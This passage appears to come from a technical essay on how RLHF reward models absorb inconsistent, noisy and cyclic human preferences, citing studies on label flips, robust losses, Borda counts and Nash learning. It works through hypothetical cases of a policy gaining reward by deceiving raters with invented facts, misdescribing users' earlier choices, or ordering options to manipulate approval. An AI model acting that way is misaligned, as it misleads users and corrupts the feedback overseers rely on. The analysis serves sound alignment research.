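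The shift would remain even if the raters worked independently. Shared conditions add another problem because they reduce the information that the raters provide together. For example, if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters, so a developer could easily mistake a large workforce for a representative one.

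This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer no data from raters to support it. Their values for f and δ are illustrative. Most of the public evidence about strain comes from content moderation, where workers look at violent and abusive material, and it is not known how many people who compare chatbot answers work under similar conditions. The most direct test would check whether raters favour validating responses more as their exposure to distressing content accumulates, but this requires records that AI companies do not usually publish.

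### What each kind offers a policy

A policy can exploit disagreement between raters only if it has some information about who is judging. In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, each summary beats one alternative two-thirds of the time and the other one-third of the time. Without information about the rater, the policy gains nothing from choosing one summary over another. If it can identify the rater, it can give Ana summary A, Ben summary B and Chloe summary C, and win every comparison.

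In the standard recipe, the reward model receives the request and the response but not the rater's identity, so the policy can adapt to raters only through clues in the request, such as an opinion the user mentions. Adapting this way isn't deceptive if all three summaries are accurate. Deception becomes a risk when raters disagree about facts, as in the example of Alex and the new astronomy.

Chatbots that remember earlier conversations have far more of this information, but having it does not guarantee approval. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study, people preferred the answer that used their stored memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one written without them in 41.9%, with the rest tied. When the researchers told the models to personalise aggressively, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. These models were following instructions and had not been trained on the participants' judgments,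 so a model with that training might do considerably better.

Inconsistency within one rater is useful to a policy only if the policy can influence when the rater judges or the wording the rater sees. If a rater guesses, every response wins half the time, so no response has an advantage. Fatigue can change a rater's verdict, but in ordinary training the policy cannot time its responses to reach a tired rater, because the developers decide who judges each response and when. They can also randomise which response appears first.

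Wording is the main exception, because the policy writes its own answers. If "90% survival rate" gets more approval than "10% mortality rate", the policy can learn to use the first phrase every time. The reactor example does not show this directly, because the wording in that example was in the user's request. A policy would need to find wording for its own responses that reliably gets approval.

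In a longer conversation, the chatbot can also affect what the rater thinks about before making a judgment. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people chose a face, accepted a different one without noticing the swap, and were influenced by it in later choices. A chatbot might similarly influence users by misdescribing what they had preferred earlier, although Wu did not test this. If training rewarded the chatbot because the user believed the false account, the behaviour would be deceptive even if the user had no settled preference to begin with.

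## How noise-tolerant models absorb inconsistent judgments

The main reply to the argument from inconsistency is that reward models already allow for contradictory judgments. The Bradley–Terry formula never gives any pick a probability of 100%, so it can fit opposite verdicts on the same pair of summaries. It works worse when raters all agree. If every rater picked summary B over summary A, the loss would keep falling as the gap between the two summaries' scores grew, so no finite gap would fit best.

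### Contradictions that the formula predicts

Suppose three summaries are worth 2, 1 and 0 points to a rater whose picks follow the Boltzmann formula. She prefers the best summary to the middle one 73% of the time, so if she judges that pair twice, she contradicts herself 39% of the time. If she judges each of the three pairs once, her picks form a cycle 12.7% of the time, about half the rate for random guessing. The two possible cycles are equally likely whatever the scores. If the cycles in a large dataset mostly run in one direction, something other than Boltzmann errors is producing them.

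How often a rater picks one summary over another also shows how strongly she prefers it. If she picks the first with probability p, its score is ln(p/(1−p)) higher than the second's. A rater who never made mistakes would always pick the better summary, so her picks would reveal only the order. Scores of 4, 3 and 0 would fit them as well as scores of 10, 3 and 0. The size of the gaps matters if a system has to take risks. A writing style that produces the best summary half the time and the worst one otherwise averages 2 points with the first set of scores and 5 with the second. It is therefore worse than a style that reliably scores 3 in the first case, but better in the second.

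*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much such comparisons could reveal with unlimited data. It studies an idealised system that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward at each step. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor γ. If a rater with Boltzmann errors compares whole runs, the frequencies of her picks determine the return of every possible run, up to one constant shared by all runs.

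Comparisons between whole runs don't fully determine the rewards for individual steps. If each state s is given any number Φ(s), and γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward for moving from s to s′, the additions cancel over a whole run, except for −Φ at the starting state. If Φ equals k at every starting state, every return falls by k and no comparison between runs changes. Error-free comparisons determine the rewards even less, because doubling every reward would not change them either.

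This result requires the exact frequency for every pair, which takes many verdicts on each. It also depends on this pattern of errors, because a rater who picks the worse option 10% of the time, however much worse it is, would again reveal only the order of their preferences, not their strength. Developers also have to know how error-prone the rater is, because a careless rater with strong preferences can produce the same frequencies as a careful rater with weak ones.

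Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that other departures from perfect choice can be informative too. They simulated people who plan in various flawed ways, then measured how well a program with an accurate model of each flaw could infer what the person wanted. In one simulation, a driver has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars regardless of how much he values speed, so his driving reveals almost nothing about that preference. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead merges if he cares little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake if he cares a lot.

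The program had to choose between four possible sets of goals. Its average loss was 0.690 for the three-step driver and 1.383 for the seven-step driver, nearly the same as for guessing (ln 4, or 1.386). Chan and colleagues tested different types of irrationality in 20 small random environments. With enough data, the program inferred goals better from irrational choices than from perfect ones, at some setting of every type except a distorted view of gains and losses.

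These results are evidence that a learner can recover someone's goals even when that person behaves inconsistently. They don't mean that careless raters are better than careful ones. Many settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, and the program in these tests was given the exact type and degree of irrationality.

### Random flips

Slips of the finger may not follow the Boltzmann pattern, since a rater can click the wrong button just as easily when one summary is far better. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, model such slips with a flip rate e, the probability that the recorded pick is the opposite of the true one. If raters truly prefer B with probability p, the data show a pick of B with probability

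$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

With p = 0.8 and e = 0.2, B keeps 64 of its 80 picks in every hundred and gains 4 of A's 20, so its share falls to 68%. The gap between the scores shrinks from ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39 to ln(68/32) ≈ 0.75.

| Flip rate e | Recorded share for B | Gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 62% | 0.49 |
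| 0.4 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 44% | −0.24 |

If picks are flipped at random at rate e, the distance between B's share of the picks and 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e. B, the better summary, therefore still gets most of the picks at any flip rate below one half. At one half the picks carry no information about which summary is better, and above it the worse summary gets most of them.

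A smaller gap keeps the policy closer to the starting model. With a penalty weight β of 0.2 and a starting share of 10%, the ideal policy writes B 99% of the time without flips and 83% of the time with a flip rate of 0.2. Flips also reduce how much training favors a summary that raters prefer because it gives a false impression. In the earlier example, 80% of raters preferred a summary with an invented three-year relationship because they did not check the post, and training raised its share from 1% to 91%. If 20% of those verdicts are flipped at random, its share rises only to 30%.

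So random inconsistency removes information, but it does not by itself reward false impressions. Two summaries that tie before the flips still tie afterwards, and one that raters would reject still loses. But the flips don't protect against deception either. A developer who lowers β to about 0.11 to make up for the smaller gaps also brings back the invented relationship at its original 91%. A rater whose choices fit the Boltzmann formula perfectly can still be fooled, as in Lang and colleagues' software example.

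Because flipped labels lose information, training can require many more comparisons. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of a policy trained with a known flip rate e, proportional to 1/(1−2e) and to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. To keep the bound the same as with no flips, a developer needs 2.8 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4. The proof assumes a simplified kind of policy and a starting model that covers the relevant outputs well, so these multiples are only a rough guide for real language models.

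### When the ranking survives

A reward model has to fit many pairs with one set of scores, so the table doesn't guarantee that it will rank every output correctly. It will do so if every pair appears equally often and there is enough data. In the best Bradley–Terry fit with a separate score for each output, each output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so under equal pairing, outputs with more wins get higher scores. Randomly flipping judgments with probability e < 1/2 changes an output's average win rate from w to (1−2e)w + e, which keeps the win rates in the same order.

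If raters compare some pairs more often than others, flipped labels can change the ranking, because they shrink large score gaps proportionally more than small ones. Suppose the true scores of four summaries are A = 3, B = 2.8, D = 1.4 and C = 0. Raters compare A only with C, B only with D, and D only with B and C. With a flip rate of 0.2, the gap of 3 between A and C shrinks to 1.22. The gaps of 1.4 between B and D and between D and C each shrink to 0.76, which puts B 1.52 above C. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, and more data of the same kind will not correct the ranking.

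Comparing A with B directly or including the flip rate in the model would help. The mistake in this example is small, since A is only 0.2 points better than B. But no developer can sample all pairs of possible texts evenly, so some distortion is likely.

### Tests with reversed labels

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) randomly reversed labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs. Because guessing gets half of the pairs right, the lower figure can be close to chance. At 78.9% of its best accuracy, a model that had reached 70% would get only 55% of pairs right.

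As Shen and colleagues reversed more labels, the probabilities that the models assigned to the preferred response moved towards 50%, which the flip formula predicts. The models did not come to favour the other response. On one dataset, reversing 30% of labels even made the predicted probabilities more accurate, apparently because the original model had been overconfident. The average calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

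Wu ran a similar test with two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, reversing 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. Wu measured the reward signal as the average score gap between the response that raters had chosen and the one they had rejected. According to a curve fitted to the results, this gap halves when 16.3% of labels are reversed for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

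Accuracy changed much less than the gap. For the smaller model it fell as follows:

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a shrinking gap hardly affects it until the gap is close to zero. A developer who monitors only accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of signal. They could also miss changes in individual verdicts. With 10% of judgments reversed, the smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 11.3% of pairs, though some of that disagreement would probably occur between any two training runs.

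The larger model kept more of its signal than the flip formula predicts. Under the formula, the smallest gaps should halve by the time the flip rate reaches 25%, and larger gaps should halve at lower rates. Wu trained each model for only one pass through the data, so the scores may not have reached the best fit. The formula seems to predict the direction of the effect well, but not its exact size.

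The scores also became more closely related to length. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% or 20% reversed, and 0.29 with 30% reversed. At 50% it fell to 0.15. Wu reports a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, but the second figure is a rank correlation, which measures only how closely the two orderings match.

The rank correlation with length is still striking at 50% reversed, because those labels carry no information about length or anything else. The scores had shrunk towards zero, and their remaining order partly followed length. Raters' errors cannot have taught the model this, since the reversals were random. It more likely comes from how the model processes text or from chance patterns in the training data. A feature unrelated to quality can thus gain influence as the labels get noisier, because the real signal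 gets weaker. At 50% reversed, the scores were no better than chance for choosing among responses. Their link to length could make a policy wordier, but wordiness alone does not create a false impression.

### Losses that allow for flips

The usual loss treats a flipped pick as a sincere one. Chowdhury and colleagues correct for this by combining the loss for the recorded pick with the loss for the opposite pick:

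$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{recorded pick}) - e\,L(\text{opposite pick})}{1-2e}$$

If B scores one point higher than A and the flip rate e is 0.2, the correction changes the loss from 0.31 to −0.02 when the recorded pick is B, and from 1.31 to 1.65 when it is A. When a rater meant to pick B, the recorded pick is B 80% of the time and A 20%, so the corrected loss averages 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss without flips. In practice nobody knows the flip rate, so developers have to try several values and see which works best on held-out data.

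Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid having to know the flip rate. They use losses for which the penalty for a pick and the penalty for the opposite pick always add up to the same constant K. The average loss under random flips is then

$$(1-e)\,\ell(z) + e\,\ell(-z) = (1-2e)\,\ell(z) + eK$$

where z is the score gap in favour of the pick. Flips rescale the loss and add a constant, so the scores that minimise it stay the same. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't have this property. Its two penalties add up to 1.63 for a gap of 1 and to 3.10 for a gap of 3, so flips push the model towards smaller gaps.

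These losses recover only the order of the outputs, not the size of the gaps between them. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the right order is enough for the trained policy to earn more true reward on average than the starting model, assuming that the data cover every pair and that the model can reach the exact minimum of the loss. A policy that improves on the starting model can still be far from the best one.

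One test used pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit tends to win. With 40% of labels flipped, a model trained with the standard loss picked the larger digit 58.3% of the time, compared with 70.8% for one of the symmetric losses. The advantage was smaller for language models. On Anthropic's data, a model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), the standard method, beat a reference response 84.5% of the time without added flips and 79.6% of the time with 40% of labels flipped. With the best symmetric loss, the win rates were 85.8% and 82.1%. GPT-4o-mini judged these contests, so its biases may affect the figures. Still, DPO's win rate fell by only about five points with 40% of labels flipped, which strongly supports the view that training can absorb random inconsistency.

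### Errors that depend on the content

All of these guarantees require errors to be unrelated to the content of the responses. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and note that people are more likely to mislabel similar responses than very different ones. That pattern alone is fairly harmless, and the Boltzmann formula already accounts for it. A rater who guesses on close calls adds no information about them, but doesn't consistently favor the worse response.

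Reversing the labels on close calls is much worse. Wu took the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps and swapped every label, which nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models. The smaller model disagreed with the version trained on uncorrupted labels on 40% of pairs, almost as many as when half the dataset was reversed at random. When Wu instead swapped the 30% with the largest gaps, it disagreed on only 23%. Wu suggests that close pairs have an outsized influence on what a reward model learns. The experiment is harsher than ordinary rating, because every label in the targeted group was wrong, while raters who find two answers hard to compare would normally get about half of them right.

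Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested errors that depend on the content of responses more generally. A program selected pairs by features of the responses, such as their length, and reversed the label on every pair it selected. The table shows results for a one-billion-parameter model trained on a version of Anthropic's data with unusually clear differences between good and bad responses. The win rate is how often another model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the starting model.

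| Training method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 98.9% | 58.6% | 87.0% | 26.9% |
| Correction with one flip rate for all pairs | 96.8% | 56.8% | 77.3% | 54.1% |
| Flip rate estimated from each pair | 99.6% | 98.8% | 88.7% | 78.6% |

Standard DPO's accuracy was 93.5% with 10% of the labels reversed, 83.5% with 20% and 73.3% with 30%. It stayed close to the share of labels that were still correct, as one would expect if the model had learned to reproduce the errors. A model can learn these errors because, unlike random ones, they are predictable from the text. Chowdhury and colleagues' method, which corrects for a single flip rate, raised accuracy to 96.7% with 10% reversed and 87.8% with 20%. At 30% its lead in accuracy had almost gone, and at 40% it was slightly less accurate than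 standard DPO, though its win rate was twice as high. A single rate cannot describe these errors because the true flip rate was 100% for some pairs and zero for the others.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to the quality of what the trained policy wrote. With only 10% of labels flipped, standard DPO still ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly, but its win rate fell from 87% to 34%. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of labels reduced accuracy from 68.2% to 51.9% but the win rate only from 67.0% to 64.4%. The damage evidently depends on the dataset as well as on the errors. Xu and colleagues think the first dataset is more vulnerable because its good and bad responses differ so much in kind, which makes it easier for a model to overfit to the wrong labels.

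Their own method, in the last row, learns a flip rate for each pair together with the policy. The test favored it because the experimenters generated the errors with a model of the same general form. But they also made its task harder by giving it only length as an input, while the errors depended on other features too.

A harder problem is that labels alone may not show which picks are errors. A preference for longer responses, for example, may be a mistake or a sound judgment. Xu and colleagues prove that their method finds the right flip rates if the policy already predicts the true preferences accurately, but flipped labels make that difficult. They trained the flip model first, then trained the two together. Without this first step, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 85.0% in one configuration with 20% of labels flipped. So the method works best if the model learns the true pattern before the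 errors, which is less likely when the errors are simple and common.

### A wrong model of the rater

Even a rater who makes no random errors can mislead a learner that misunderstands how she chooses. Chan and colleagues gave their program data from people with various biases, but had it assume that they made ordinary Boltzmann errors. Its inferences were often so poor that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess about what the person wanted. Using the wrong model made a much larger difference than the type of irrationality did when the program had the right model.

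In one example, a simulated person on a grid can walk to a nearby reward or a larger one farther away. She plans only a few steps ahead, so she overlooks the distant reward and goes to the near one. The program is built on the assumption that she considered both, so it infers that the near reward must be worth almost as much to her. More observations of the same walk would only strengthen that inference.

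A similar mistake is possible with text. If raters stop reading halfway through a response, their choices won't depend on errors in the second half. A reward model built on the assumption that they read everything will not penalize those errors, as if the raters had seen them and did not mind. Correcting for random flips would not change this result.

A developer may not need to know exactly how people choose. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a program that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann errors. It still did better when it assumed one kind of short-sighted planning and the person had another. Each simulated person had only one bias and acted in a very small environment, while a real rater may skim, guess and favour long answers within the same hour. But the results suggest that when raters stop reading early,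 a rough estimate of where they stop could be more useful than many more verdicts.

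## What learners do with preference cycles

Random flips shrink the gaps between scores, but they leave a true ranking for the reward model to learn. A preference cycle has no such ranking. Suppose three summaries of the beach-date post contain no false statements. A is the shortest, B is the most precise, and C covers the most. Raters who have read the post prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time.

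### Why no score fits

No set of scores can fit a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, because scoring A above B and B above C also puts A above C. A larger reward model or more data would not help. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) also prove, in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, that if there are no exact ties and no cycles, some set of scores agrees with every majority.

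The scores cannot reproduce the actual percentages. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70–30 split requires a score gap of ln(70/30), about 0.85, so the three splits in the cycle require gaps that add up to 2.54. But the gaps from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A must add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use this argument in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* for a cycle with two-thirds majorities.

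Percentages can fail this test even without a cycle. If raters prefer A to B and B to C 70% of the time each, the formula requires them to prefer A to C 84% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, the ranking A, B, C still matches the majority preference for every pair, but no set of scores reproduces all three percentages.

Disagreement among raters with fixed rankings could not produce the 70% cycle. Any one ranking can match at most two of the three majorities, so the three percentages could add up to at most 200%, but they add up to 210%. If every rater judged all three pairs, at least a tenth of them would have to side with all three majorities, which would make their own preferences cyclic. Three equal groups with the rankings of Ana, Ben and Chloe reach the 200% limit, with a two-thirds majority on each pair.

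### Sampling decides the ranking

If raters see all three pairs equally often, each summary wins half of its comparisons, so the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score. The reward model then predicts 50% for every pair, with an average loss of 0.693 per pick. Predicting 70% for the preferred summary in each pair would reduce the loss to 0.611, but no set of scores can do that for all three pairs. Since the scores are equal, the ideal policy is the same as the starting policy, whatever the penalty weight β.

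This changes if some pairs appear more often than others. The table shows what happens as the A–B pair becomes more common, with β = 0.2 and a starting model that writes each summary a third of the time.

| Frequency of A–B relative to each other pair | Score of A | Score of C | Score of B | A's share of the policy's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Twice | 0.16 | 0 | −0.16 | 61% |
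| Ten times | 0.36 | 0 | −0.36 | 84% |

In the last row, the reward model ranks A above C and C above B, although raters prefer C to A and B to C. This order contradicts two of the three majority preferences, while the order A, B, C would have contradicted only one. This happens because B is compared with A, which usually beats it, ten times as often as with C. B therefore loses most of its comparisons, while C wins half.

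Oversampling B–C would put B on top in the same way, and oversampling C–A would put C on top. Oversampling can also be unintentional. If developers draw pairs from a model that writes A and B ten times as often as C, the A–B pair appears ten times as often as each of the other pairs. If training starts from that model, the ideal policy with β = 0.2 writes A 96% of the time and C less than 2%.

If the developers then collect fresh comparisons of the new policy's outputs, C is compared mostly with A and usually wins, so C gets the highest score. If the KL penalty now applies to changes from the new policy, C's share rises to about 45%. Further rounds would favour C until B, which usually beats C, gained the advantage. Eventually the advantage would return to A. In each of the first two rounds, raters prefer the new policy's outputs to the old one's about 58% of the time, so a developer who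 checked only that figure would think the policy was steadily improving.

Dong and colleagues studied repeated training of this kind, in which the reward model and its representation of the text also change. They proved that such training can settle only when every output the policy still produces has the same score. In their ten-round simulation, the reward model's total loss above the unavoidable minimum from random error increased over the rounds.

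### Pooled raters and the Borda count

The link between wins and scores also explains what happens when a developer pools raters who want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. The paper proves that if all pairs appear equally often, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average probability that an output beats the others. The Borda count is named after a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place in each voter's ranking.

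A Borda winner can lose to another output in a direct comparison, even without a cycle. Suppose 60% of raters rank three summaries A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average win rate is 70%. The reward model therefore scores B about 0.3 points above A, although most raters prefer A. Without C in the comparisons, A would lead by 0.4, so including C changes the result even though every rater ranks it below B.

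The majority could get its way by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40% and put A first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can give raters this incentive to misreport their preferences. In this case the raters, not the policy, are being deceptive.

Pooling can also harm people whose needs are unusual. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of users who find it a slight nuisance, and 10 to the other 20%. Including it is worth 1.2 points per user on average, but users reject it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

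The researchers tested hidden context on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, where raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on helpfulness judgments preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, and one trained only on harmlessness judgments did so 3.7% of the time. A model trained on both kinds of judgment preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time.

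They then trained a reward model to give each answer a range of possible scores and ranked answers by the low end of the range. This cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Contradictory instructions had evidently made the pooled reward model less safe than one trained only on harmlessness. But an answer can be openly harmful, so this failure does not require anyone to hold a false belief.

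### Nash learning and mixed answers

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method that does without scores, called Nash learning from human feedback. It trains a model to estimate the probability that people prefer one response to another, given both responses. It then looks for a policy that no rival policy would beat more than half the time. Leaving out the KL penalty, this is

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

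where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a rater prefers a response from π to one from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own.

In the 70% cycle, a policy that always wrote A would lose 70% of the time to one that always wrote C. A policy that split its output evenly between A and B would lose 60% of the time to one that always wrote A. Only an even mixture of all three summaries would never lose more than half the time to another policy, because it wins exactly half the time against each summary. Sampling the A–B pair ten times as often would not change this solution, as long as every pair had enough comparisons to estimate the percentages.

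An option's share of the mixture doesn't depend only on its popularity. If raters preferred A to B 90% of the time and the other two majorities stayed at 70%, the equilibrium would be 50% C and 25% each of A and B. C's share grows because B, the option that beats C, now loses more heavily to A and is therefore less useful against C.

A preference cycle does not always make the Nash policy mix responses. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them, by margins as small as 51–49, so the Nash policy produces only the fourth. They prove that, without ties, the Nash policy is a mixture exactly when no response beats all the others.

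Nash learning therefore doesn't generally reproduce the raters' split of opinion. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that with only two responses and no KL penalty, both ordinary RLHF and Nash learning always choose the one the majority prefers, even if the majority is tiny. They propose a method that gives each group's favourite response a share related to the group's size. Pairwise comparisons cannot always reveal the group sizes, so the method estimates which sizes are compatible with the data.

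### How common cycles are

Liu and colleagues estimated how often majorities form a cycle when every rater has a fixed ranking. They randomly drew the share of raters holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle.

With many responses, a cycle becomes almost certain. Suppose three raters each choose a ranking at random. Their rankings of any three responses can combine in 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. Ten responses contain 120 sets of three, so such a panel would produce between six and seven cycles on average. Liu and colleagues prove that for panels of three or more raters, the chance of no cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows.

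The proof also covers raters who tend to rank better responses higher, as long as the differences in quality stay within fixed limits. Each response has a positive weight, and a rater draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest, and so on. Under this model, the probability that a rater ranks one response above another follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so in a very large population the majorities would follow the weights and there would be no cycles among responses with different weights. The cycles appear because a small panel can reverse a close majority by chance. The result is good evidence that data from small panels will contain cycles, but much weaker evidence that the population has cyclic preferences.

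Dong and colleagues measured a related problem in existing data. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then computes a score from the list. The model has some loss that a perfect predictor of the raters' percentages would avoid, and Dong and colleagues divide this loss into two parts. These are embedding loss, which comes from responses that the embedding fails to tell apart, and agreement cost, which comes from percentages that no single set of scores can reproduce.

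In the 70% cycle with equal sampling, a reward model that can tell all three summaries apart has an agreement loss of 0.082 per comparison. If its embedding cannot distinguish A from C, the two together beat B half the time, so the model cannot detect the cycle. The agreement loss falls to zero, but the embedding loss is now 0.082.

The researchers tested this on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot dialogues. More detailed embeddings reduced the embedding loss and increased the agreement cost, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. It is puzzling that the total rose with further detail. If a finer embedding keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one, a reward model can ignore the extra ones, so the best possible fit on the same comparisons cannot get worse. The increase may therefore reflect how the researchers fitted the scores.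 Agreement cost also includes percentages that do not add up even without a cycle, so these results do not show how common cycles are.

### How much satisfaction is lost

Even when a ranking exists, it may serve users badly on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average value a policy could give users to the average value the trained policy gives them. If the distortion is 3, training can guarantee only a third of the best achievable average value.

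In the paper's model, each response is worth between 0 and 1 to each user. Users choose by the Boltzmann formula, with the difference in value multiplied by k, which measures how reliably they choose what is better for them. (k is β in the paper, but β is already the penalty weight here.) With k = 5, a user chooses a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 more than 99% of the time.

Some loss is unavoidable, because comparisons reveal little about very strong preferences. Suppose 20% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and the others at 0.1. With k = 5, A wins almost exactly half its comparisons. But it is worth 0.20 on average and each of the others only 0.08, so a learner that cannot tell them apart may lose 60% of the available value. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison and there are many responses, no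 method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

This bound is about 2.5 for k = 5 and 5 for k = 10, and Nash learning achieves it. Ordinary RLHF without a KL limit has a distortion of at least roughly k when k is large, and at most the square of the expression above. With a KL limit, its distortion can grow exponentially with k.

The exponential case depends on which pairs raters see. In the proof, nearly all comparisons involve a third response, C, that the starting model almost never produces. The KL limit keeps the policy from moving to C, so it can only shift between A and B. But the scores for A and B come almost entirely from comparisons with C, and those scores can put A and B in the wrong order. Gölz and colleagues left open how bad RLHF could be if the compared responses came from the starting model.

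In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues address this case for a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the scores can be. They conclude that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the compared responses and the starting model, not from a basic property of RLHF. In what they call a representative regime, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to k × B, where B bounds the difference between the logarithms of the two sets of probabilities. Without a mismatch, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible.

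The two results are compatible because the earlier proof explicitly relied on a mismatch. In practice, the exponential case matters more for teams that reuse someone else's preference data or reward model than for teams that collect comparisons of their own model's outputs. If a response is 100 times as common in the comparison data as in the starting model's output, B is at least ln 100, or about 4.6.

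The ranking of a cycle is no less arbitrary when the mismatch is avoided. In the earlier example, the compared responses came from the starting model itself, and A still won because that model wrote A and B ten times as often as C.

### A cycle without deception

In the 70% cycle, the raters have read the post and all three summaries are true. Equal sampling leaves the policy indifferent, unequal sampling makes it favour an arbitrary summary, and Nash learning makes it mix all three. None of these policies gives a rater a false belief, so the cycle is a counterexample to the claim that inconsistent feedback necessarily trains deception. It is stronger than the earlier counterexample with two accurate summaries, because a fixed ranking plus random error could explain the raters' picks in that case but not in this one.

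Real models can also write false summaries, so we can add the summary with the invented three-year relationship as D. If the raters check the post, D beats each of the others only 10% of the time, and all pairs are sampled equally, then A, B and C score 0 and D scores −2.2. With β = 0.2, training divides D's odds relative to each true summary by about 59,000. The Nash policy without a KL penalty never writes D.

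If the raters do not check and D wins 80% of the time, training favours D exactly as strongly as in the earlier example, where the honest summaries tied. The cycle among the honest summaries neither helps nor hurts D.

### Control over the comparisons

In these examples the developers decide who compares what, but a policy that controls the comparisons can exploit a cycle. Suppose a chatbot shows a user two of the summaries, keeps the one the user prefers, and then compares it with the third. If A comes last, it faces B 70% of the time and C 30% of the time, so the user ends up with A in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of cases. If A is in the first pair, it has to beat both B and C, which happens only 21% of the time. The chatbot could therefore nearly triple the chance that the user chooses A by showing it last, without saying anything false about any summary.

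Ordinary training would reward this only if the chatbot gained something from the user choosing A. It is more likely to reward approval of each revision. Suppose users start with A, and the chatbot offers to replace it with C, then B, then A again. If they accept each offer with probability 0.7, 34% accept all three and end up with the summary they started with, while the chatbot earns approval for three improvements. Economists call a similar sequence of trades a money pump when the person pays a small fee each time.

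A policy has much less control in the standard recipe, where it writes one response at a time and developers choose which pairs to compare. In the example with the 60–40 split, adding the weak summary C to the comparisons helps B overtake A. But a policy gains nothing immediately by writing C, because C gets the lowest score of the three. To exploit the effect, it would have to accept a lower reward now to change the next reward model, and training on the current scores does not reinforce doing so.

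Reordering the summaries steers the user's choice but doesn't necessarily deceive them. A user who has read all three, knows the order is arbitrary and still picks A at the end has no false belief for the chatbot to exploit. It is less clear whether leaving C out is deceptive. The user might choose A over B because they assume the chatbot has shown them the best options, even though they would usually prefer C to A.

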